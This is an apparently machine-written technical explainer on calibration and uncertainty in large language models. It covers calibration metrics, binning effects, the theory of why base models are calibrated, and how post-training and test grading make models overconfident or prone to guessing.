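# Calibration and uncertainty in large language models: model size, ensembles and stated probabilities

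## What calibration is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. The idea is older than language models. Meteorologists were scoring rain forecasts by 1950, and much of the mathematics researchers now apply to language models comes from weather forecasting and statistics.

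Pretraining produces a base model by training a network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both still compute a probability for each possible next token, but probabilities that are well calibrated in the base model may not be after post-training.

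Calibration matters because it lets people act on a forecast without knowing how it was produced. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and going without it in the rain means a loss of 0.9, so a person who knew the true chance of rain would carry it whenever that chance was at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, a person who sees only the forecast does best by applying the same rule to it, and this holds for every decision and every set of losses. Taking a miscalibrated forecast at face value is a mistake for at least one decision.

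### Four sources of a probability

A token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the token or tokens that make up an answer. It is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, listed the options of multiple-choice questions under letters and compared the probabilities of the letters. In free text the same answer has many wordings. "Washington" competes for probability with "George Washington, the first US president", and a low figure for either string tells little about the answer itself. Length is a further nuisance, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 make 0.36. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities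 instead,

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\Big),$$

where $x$ is the question and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are the tokens of the answer. Here that gives 0.6. The geometric mean removes the penalty on long answers, but it is no longer the probability of any particular event, so its calibration is purely a matter for testing.

Sampled agreement is the share of answers that have the same meaning when the model is asked one question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, the confidence is 0.6, as in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). Answers must be matched by meaning because comparing strings would count two phrasings of one answer as a disagreement. Each sample from a reasoning model is a complete run with its own chain of reasoning,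 so ten samples take ten times as much compute as one.

An ensemble consists of several models. In a deep ensemble, developers train networks separately from different random starting points and average their predictions, $\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} q_s(y)$ for $S$ networks. The average is a probability, and disagreement among the networks is another signal of uncertainty. The average can also roughly approximate the Bayesian model average, which weights each parameter setting's prediction by that setting's probability given the training data.

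A stated probability, which papers call verbalized confidence, is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "85%". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers prompt the model for a number alongside its final answer and divide that number by 100. If they have several samples, they average the numbers given with the most common answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that the method is practical because it needs only one reply and no access to the model's internals. However, the wording of the request can change the number.

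### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The same tests apply to all four sources. Let $C$ be the confidence in an answer and let $Z$ be the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that occurs. A reliability diagram shows how nearly this holds. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis, so that perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, points above it underconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which credits the diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), includes such plots because they show the whole range of confidence where a single figure would compress it.

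The usual single figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Naeini and colleagues introduced the acronym in 2015, and later work commonly cites *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) for the measure. To compute it, one sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and takes the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert ,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with mean confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$.

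Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its confidence is 90%, and 40 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its confidence is 60%, and 30 are right. The 60% group has an accuracy of 60%, so it lies on the diagonal. The 90% group has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.1. This group makes up half of the questions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

### Proper scoring rules

ECE compares averages over groups. A scoring rule instead grades every answer separately. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and the log score is the mean of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

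$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. They differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores 0.98 under Brier, which has a maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no upper limit. Pretraining minimises the log score on the next token.

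Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, puts the condition in terms of the expected score $s(p,q)$ of a forecast $p$ when the outcome follows the distribution $q$. The rule is proper if $s(p,q) \ge s(q,q)$ for all $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only at $p = q$. For the Brier score with a yes-or-no outcome, the check takes one line:

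$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p = q$. Using the absolute difference $\lvert p - z\rvert$ as the penalty would reward exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

In the 100-question example the Brier score is 0.205. The 90% group contributes $40 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.81 = 8.5$ and the 60% group $30 \times 0.16 + 20 \times 0.36 = 12$, which together make 20.5 over 100 answers. Grouping the answers by their exact confidence splits the score into three parts:

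$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{outcome variance}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy, here 0.7. The reliability term, in spite of its name, measures a fault: it is the average squared distance from the diagonal, $0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from one another in accuracy. The two groups stand at 80% and 60%, each 0.1 away from 70%, so resolution is 0.01. The outcome variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and $0.005 - 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205$. Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, with other measures of distance in place of the squares.

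The outcome variance depends only on accuracy, which makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. A model that is right 95% of the time gets a score of 0.0475 with a constant confidence of 95%, and a model that is almost always wrong can do equally well with a constant confidence near zero. Kadavath and colleagues saw this on a programming test, where their smallest models had low Brier scores because nearly all of their programs failed and a low probability was an easy guess.

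### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Now suppose the model gives 70% confidence on each of the 100 questions. Since 70 answers are right, the ECE is 0 and the Brier score is 0.21, which is entirely the variance of the outcomes. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every question.

Discrimination, which some papers call failure prediction, is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the original example there are $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 pairs, the wrong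 one does in 300, and 1,000 are ties, so the AUROC is $(800 + 500)/2{,}100 = 0.62$. Giving every answer 70% confidence yields an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

The table below compares these cases with two others on the same 100 questions. Each distinct confidence value has its own bin.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 questions (40 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
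| The same, with 90% corrected to 80% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all 70 right answers, 50% on all 30 wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.187 | 0.566 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row has by far the worst ECE but the best result on both proper scores, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Milder versions of this pattern occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports high ECE together with strong discrimination in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Their confidence fell towards zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a threshold.

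Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Recalibration replaces each confidence $c$ with $g(c)$, where $g$ is a function fitted on held-out questions. Temperature scaling, a popular form, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that recalibration can lower only the reliability part of a proper score. If $g$ never reverses the order of two confidences, AUROC also stays the same, apart from the effect of any ties $g$ creates. In the second row of the table, correcting 90% to 80% removes the 0.005 of reliability error and leaves AUROC at 0.62. If a model gives every answer 70%, recalibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because $g$ gives them all the same new confidence.

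ECE is not a proper scoring rule, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats. A forecaster that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question already has an ECE of zero, so it can't improve its score by giving higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE.

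### How binning changes the result

ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Some researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) does. Others, including Kadavath and colleagues, use ten bins that each hold the same number of answers. The argument for equal counts is that the estimate should concentrate on the regions where the predictions lie (*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, 2026). Language models often give most answers a high confidence, so the lower bins can be almost empty when all bins have the same width.

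Wide bins hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. If 35 of the 50 answers at 60% in the example were right, that group would be underconfident by 0.1 and the other overconfident by 0.1. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.1. With a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so the ECE would be zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. For an image classifier on ImageNet, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

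Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If a bin holds 13 answers and the true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone. ECE takes absolute values, so these errors add up across bins instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 examples and 15 equal-width bins, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. Bins with equal counts had less bias. Choosing a recalibration method by the standard estimate gave the best method for three of ten image models, compared with seven when using an estimate that adapts the number of bins to the data.

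A deeper problem is that, by definition, ECE can change sharply when predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu consider two cases, one always false and one always true, and a predictor that gives both 50%. Its ECE is zero. If the prediction for the false case moves to 49.9% and the one for the true case to 50.1%, ECE rises to 0.499. Binning hides this jump when the number of equal-width bins is odd, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, but not when it is even, because a bin boundary at 50% separates them. Real models seem to behave better. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, built a smoothed version of ECE without such jumps and found, in initial experiments on trained image classifiers, that binned ECE tracked it closely. Binned ECE is still sensitive to bin count and sample size, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between papers that bin differently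 is weak evidence of a difference between models.

Some researchers report the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight. In the original example it is 0.07, the square root of the reliability term. On questions with several options, researchers may test only the probability of the top option or the probabilities of all the options. Kumar and colleagues use a medical example to explain why the less likely options can matter. A patient whose most likely diagnosis is a benign tumour, at 50%, also needs the 10% probability of an aggressive cancer to be right.

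### Calibration holds for a set of questions

Calibration is formally defined over a distribution of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A change in the distribution can therefore make a model poorly calibrated even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on questions where its accuracy is 70%. On a harder set where its accuracy is 40%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30.

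*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models stated changed with difficulty, but too little. One of its question sets, LifeEval, has four levels of difficulty set by a radius in years, and a smaller radius makes the task harder. At a radius of 20 years, the models stated 80.5% on average and were right 92.0% of the time. At the smallest radius, they stated 34.2% and were right less often than that. The same models therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on the mix of questions. A test set that combines both levels could show good calibration because the errors offset each other.

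A model trained to estimate its chance of answering one kind of question correctly may not estimate well on other kinds. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to make this estimate from the question alone. When the model was trained only on trivia questions, its Brier score was 0.151 on new trivia questions and 0.431 on Lambada, a test of story completion. Always estimating 50% would have scored 0.25. The Lambada estimates were uniformly too low, and the score improved to 0.108 when the training included Lambada and two other tasks.

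Probabilities can also be calibrated across a whole population but miscalibrated for a small part of it, such as patients with an unusual medical history. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many subgroups. Even then, two calibrated forecasters may disagree about a single case. Gopalan and Hu note that one may give a 60% chance of rain and another 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

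### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric if it remains even for a perfect predictor, and epistemic if more data or a better model would remove it. A probability of 50% can reflect either kind. Before the toss of a fair coin, 50% is the best anyone can do, but when the question is which of two cities is larger, 50% reflects only missing knowledge. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what information the predictor has. For example, the next word of a letter is partly unpredictable from the words before it, but less so for someone who also knows what the writer intends.

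Calibration does not separate irreducible uncertainty from uncertainty that comes from ignoring available information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common contexts, one where an event happens 90% of the time and one where it happens 10% of the time. A predictor that ignores the context and always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time overall. Its Brier score is 0.25. A predictor that used the context perfectly would still score 0.09, and the remaining 0.16 comes from ignoring the context.

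The same holds for whole vocabularies. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, consider a unigram predictor, which gives each token its overall frequency in the language whatever text has come before. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the predictor gives it 5% at every position, and "the" does follow at 5% of those positions. The same reasoning covers every other token, so the predictor is fully calibrated, though it could not complete a sentence. For any calibrated predictor $q$ of the next token $Y$ from a context $X$, the expected log loss equals the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out they are), and that entropy has two parts:

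$$\mathbb{E}\,H(q_X) \;=\; \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q_X)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric part is the uncertainty about the next token that remains given the full context. The epistemic part is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction leaves out. In the example with two contexts, the constant 50% prediction has an entropy of 0.693 in natural-log units, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. The prediction alone does not show this split. Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal part of the epistemic uncertainty, but only where the members make different errors. If every member gave 50% in both contexts, they would agree completely, and the ensemble would reveal none of the 0.368.

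## Why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities and later training disturbs them

Pretraining minimises a proper score, the log score on the next token, so it is unsurprising that a base model's token probabilities are calibrated. On a multiple-choice question, the whole answer is a single letter, so these are also calibrated probabilities for the answers. In free text, however, the training loss contains no term for the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are still often well calibrated over meanings, and proposed a mechanism to explain both this calibration and the cases where it fails.

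### Probabilities over meanings

The theory starts from a function $B$ that sorts replies into classes. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one class, and every reply that names Rome falls into another. The probability of class $k$ for a question $x$ is the total probability of the replies in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its most probable class, and its answer counts as right if the reference answer belongs to that class. Adding up the probabilities of all possible strings is infeasible, so researchers estimate the confidence by sampling replies and taking the share that fall in the most common class. When $B$ groups replies by meaning, calibration of this confidence is called calibration over meanings. $B$ can also group replies in any other way, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping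 but not for another.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

If a model has a confidence of 70% on some set of questions but is right only 60% of the time, a simple correction would lower its loss. The correction multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest class by 0.643 and leaves the other replies alone. The largest class falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the rest stays at 0.30, and rescaling the total to 1 gives 60% and 40%. Different wordings of the same answer keep their relative probabilities.

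In general, let $c$ be the confidence and $a$ the accuracy on the set, and multiply the largest class by $e^t$. The average log loss changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \ln\!\big(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\big) - a\,t .$$

The slope of this function at $t = 0$ is $c - a$, so a small step reduces the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ, downwards if confidence is higher and upwards if it is lower. If the two are equal, no step of any size reduces the loss, because the function is convex. In the example, the correction reduces log loss by 0.023 per question. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce log loss, so it should already have made this correction.

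Nakkiran and colleagues formalize this argument as a theorem. They consider corrections that depend only on the model's confidence. A function $\tau$ assigns each confidence level a value of $t$ between −1 and 1, for instance −0.44 at 70% and zero everywhere else. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such correction lowers its expected loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of $B$ if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. This holds for every model, every $B$ and every distribution of questions. They also prove a more general version, in which a model close to meeting one condition is also close to meeting the other.

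Local optimality is a weak condition, so real models plausibly meet it. Even a forecaster that predicts the average frequency for every case meets it, because rescaling its confidence would not improve its score.

### Correcting an answer one token at a time

A language model never handles the probability of a whole reply. It produces one token at a time, so any reduction in its confidence in Paris has to begin with the first token. Let $g_i$ be the probability, given the question and the first $i$ tokens of the reply, that the reply will end up in the largest class. Before the first token this is simply the confidence, $g_0 = c$. The correction then amounts to multiplying the probability of the $i$-th token by

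$$\frac{1 + (e^{t}-1)\,g_i}{1 + (e^{t}-1)\,g_{i-1}} .$$

In the 70% example, consider three possible first tokens. If the first token is "Paris", the reply is certain to belong to the Paris class, so $g_1 = 1$ and the multiplier is 0.86. If it is "Rome", $g_1 = 0$ and the multiplier is 1.33. If it is "It", the reply could still become "It's Paris" or "It's Rome", so $g_1$ stays at 0.7 and the multiplier is 1. The adjustment then happens only at the name of the city.

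To apply the correction, the network has to compute the 70% from the question alone, before writing anything. That figure determines both the size of $t$ and the denominator for the first token. To compute it, the network has to predict how its own replies would divide among the possible answers, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. This prediction is easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for a problem that takes a page of algebra to solve.

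The argument as a whole has three links, and only the equivalence has a complete proof.

| Link in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration over classes is equivalent to local loss optimality | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves a base model locally loss-optimal for any correction that is easy to learn | Assumed, with partial support from a related theorem |
| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers | Proof that a small circuit can compute the correction from the values $g_i$, but not that training finds it |

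The related theorem, by Błasiok and colleagues in 2024, shows roughly that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks makes all those corrections unnecessary. It assumes that training reaches the minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues consider their own assumption plausible because it requires only that no easy way to reduce the loss remains after training.

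The theory also requires the test questions to resemble part of the pretraining data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The question format may matter, because Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options.

### Tests on base models

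Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions. Base models should be calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answer directly. Post-training that does not use the log loss can break this calibration. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can also break it.

They tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard). Each prompt contained five examples that set the style of the reply, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They sampled 50 replies per question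 on up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They grouped the answers by text matching where possible and used another language model where it was not.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, and model size made no clear difference. For sentence answers, the examples in the prompt varied in structure to encourage different wordings of the same answer. Calibration did not suffer, which suggests that it does not depend on the exact string.

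A further experiment tested the proposed cause. The researchers took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the frozen network, to name at once the answer that the model would have reached. The training data were the model's own 50 answers to each GSM8K question, right or wrong. They then measured how far the probe's predictions $q$ remained from the model's real distribution of answers:

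$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(B(z) \mid x)\big] - H(\pi_x),$$

where $z$ is a reply sampled from the original model and $H(\pi_x)$ is the entropy of its answers. The gap is zero for a perfect probe. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. The large gaps belonged to the chain-of-thought runs and to the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it replied in sentences. Computing the gap requires no correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to predict poor calibration on questions that nobody has graded. The evidence consists of only 15 points from one model family and one dataset, however, and much of the correlation comes from the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers.

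The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers are less consistently calibrated. Their developers care about the error rate and often continue training after the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before that point, which leaves the model closer to local loss optimality.

### Why chain of thought makes base models underconfident

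Base models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. The questions were the same, so mathematics can't explain the change.

The underconfidence arises because the share of votes for an answer estimates the chance that a single chain of reasoning is right, which can be lower than the chance that the most common answer is right. Suppose each chain reaches the right answer with probability 0.7 and the failures are spread over several wrong answers. About 35 of 50 samples will agree, so the confidence is about 70%, but the most common answer is right on almost every such question, so the accuracy is close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a weak plurality of the votes.

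Raising the confidence to match would lower the loss, just as lowering it did in the Paris example. But the network would have to favour, from the first words, chains that end in the leading answer, before it has done the arithmetic that determines that answer. It can't make this correction because finding the leading answer requires the extra computation that makes chain of thought useful.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. Whether a model is underconfident or overconfident therefore depends on its training as well as on the chain of thought.

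### Early evidence on post-training, and temperature scaling

Researchers saw post-training disturb calibration before they had a theory to explain it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic briefly examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. The probabilities these models assigned to answer options looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

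A single temperature repaired most of the damage. Temperature scaling with a constant $T$ changes the option probabilities $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution without changing which option comes first. At $T = 2.5$, a model that had given one option 97% and three others 1% each would give its first choice about 68%. Kadavath and colleagues used 2.5 on three different evaluations and found that it largely fixed the model's calibration on all of them. This suggests that RLHF had acted much like a uniform drop in temperature, leaving the order of the options intact. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

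The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known example. It uses part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI calculated these errors from the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with errors calculated from the chosen option alone.

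Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. *BaseCal* (2026) extends the comparison to free-form questions and finds the base models better calibrated in all three model families it covers. Both papers use the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. *SupportCal* fits a single temperature that brings the post-trained model into line with its base model, so it doesn't need the questions with known answers that ordinary temperature scaling requires. One version of *BaseCal* runs the post-trained model's reply through the base model and uses the base model's confidence in that reply. Both methods require access to the base model, and neither can achieve better calibration than the base model has on the same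 questions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without a chat template. Assistants expect this template and base models don't need it, but it alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in calibration.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which still minimises the log loss as the model learns to reproduce example replies. Preference training often follows. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO's objective is not a proper scoring rule, so the equivalence between calibration and minimal loss no longer applies. A DPO model may still be calibrated, but the theory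 no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models in the larger set were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence.

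Supervised fine-tuning sometimes harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on MMLU and found that supervised instruction tuning alone made them markedly overconfident. *BaseCal* found that several kinds of post-training impaired the calibration of the Olmo 2 models. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to "RL instruction-tuning" in their 2025 preprint, but broadened this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in their ICLR 2026 abstract.

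These results need not contradict the theory. Minimising the log loss favours calibration on the training data, which in fine-tuning are example conversations rather than exam questions. Huang and colleagues treat MMLU as outside the fine-tuning distribution. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the network's internal features less diverse, and cite a bound that links this to worse calibration on new data. The bound relies on idealised conditions, such as Gaussian features, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it. The measurements also differ, since Huang and colleagues examined token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while Nakkiran and colleagues examined agreement among sampled answers to open-ended questions.

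Huang and colleagues' remedy is label smoothing, which lowers the correct token's training target from 1 to $1-\beta+\beta/K$ and gives every other token a target of $\beta/K$, where $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Putting all the probability on one token then no longer minimizes the loss. Label smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller for models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters.

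### Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model writes a solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A small example shows why this reward does not favour calibration. Consider a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

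$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi .$$

Suppose answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B is correct otherwise, and a model gives A with probability $\pi$ and B the rest of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward rises with $\pi$, from 0.52 at $\pi = 0.6$ to 0.60 at $\pi = 1$. The expected log loss, however, is lowest at $\pi = 0.6$, where it is 0.67, and reaches 1.85 at $\pi = 0.99$. Pretraining thus holds the probability at 60%, while the correctness reward pushes it towards certainty without making the model any better informed. After such training, 50 samples could all agree on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

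*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the same tendency appears in practice, where training for the highest average reward can leave most of the probability on a single output. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning on verifiable answers makes models too confident in wrong answers. In their theoretical analysis, the gradient that raises accuracy conflicts with the gradient that lowers calibration error. In the example above, the two gradients point in opposite directions once $\pi$ passes 0.6. In experiments on mathematics and code, Ma and colleagues separated the two objectives and improved calibration while matching the standard method's accuracy, so better reasoning does not seem to require overconfidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also takes it as established that right-or-wrong rewards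 harm calibration, and adds a reward for agreement among correct samples and disagreement among incorrect ones.

The confidence of such models is still informative, but only at some points in their reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measures confidence before, during and after the chain of thought. It compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of the model's own output. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had settled on an approach to the problem. After distillation, confidence was useful early in the chain but could later become inversely calibrated, with higher confidence accompanying lower accuracy. When answers from a reinforcement-trained model were selected using confidence from only the reliable part of the chain, accuracy was 6.1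 points higher than with a majority vote.

These findings support part of Kadavath and colleagues' warning. A single temperature can correct probabilities that are too sharp by a similar amount everywhere, but not a signal that is informative at one point in the reasoning and misleading at another.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about questions a model should not answer, comparing language models to students taking a hard exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a student who is right with probability $p$ expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing is better even at $p = 0.01$. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

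*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that this kind of grading is nearly universal. It lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for some falsehoods but trace others to pretraining, because a model cannot avoid false statements that it cannot distinguish from facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived lower bounds on the rate of such errors, even under ideal conditions. For example, if the training data barely mention an obscure person, a calibrated base model would spread its probability for that person's birthday over the whole year, and almost any date it produced would be wrong. But repeated samples would disagree, which would reveal that the model did not have the answer. If training then rewards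 the model for committing to one date, the error remains but the samples no longer disagree.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the tests that dominate leaderboards instead of adding new tests for hallucination. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, suggests one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for errors, answering pays only if

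$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes it worthwhile to answer above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Under such a rule, the model only has to judge whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the rule would not reward the model for accurately distinguishing 80% confidence from 95%.

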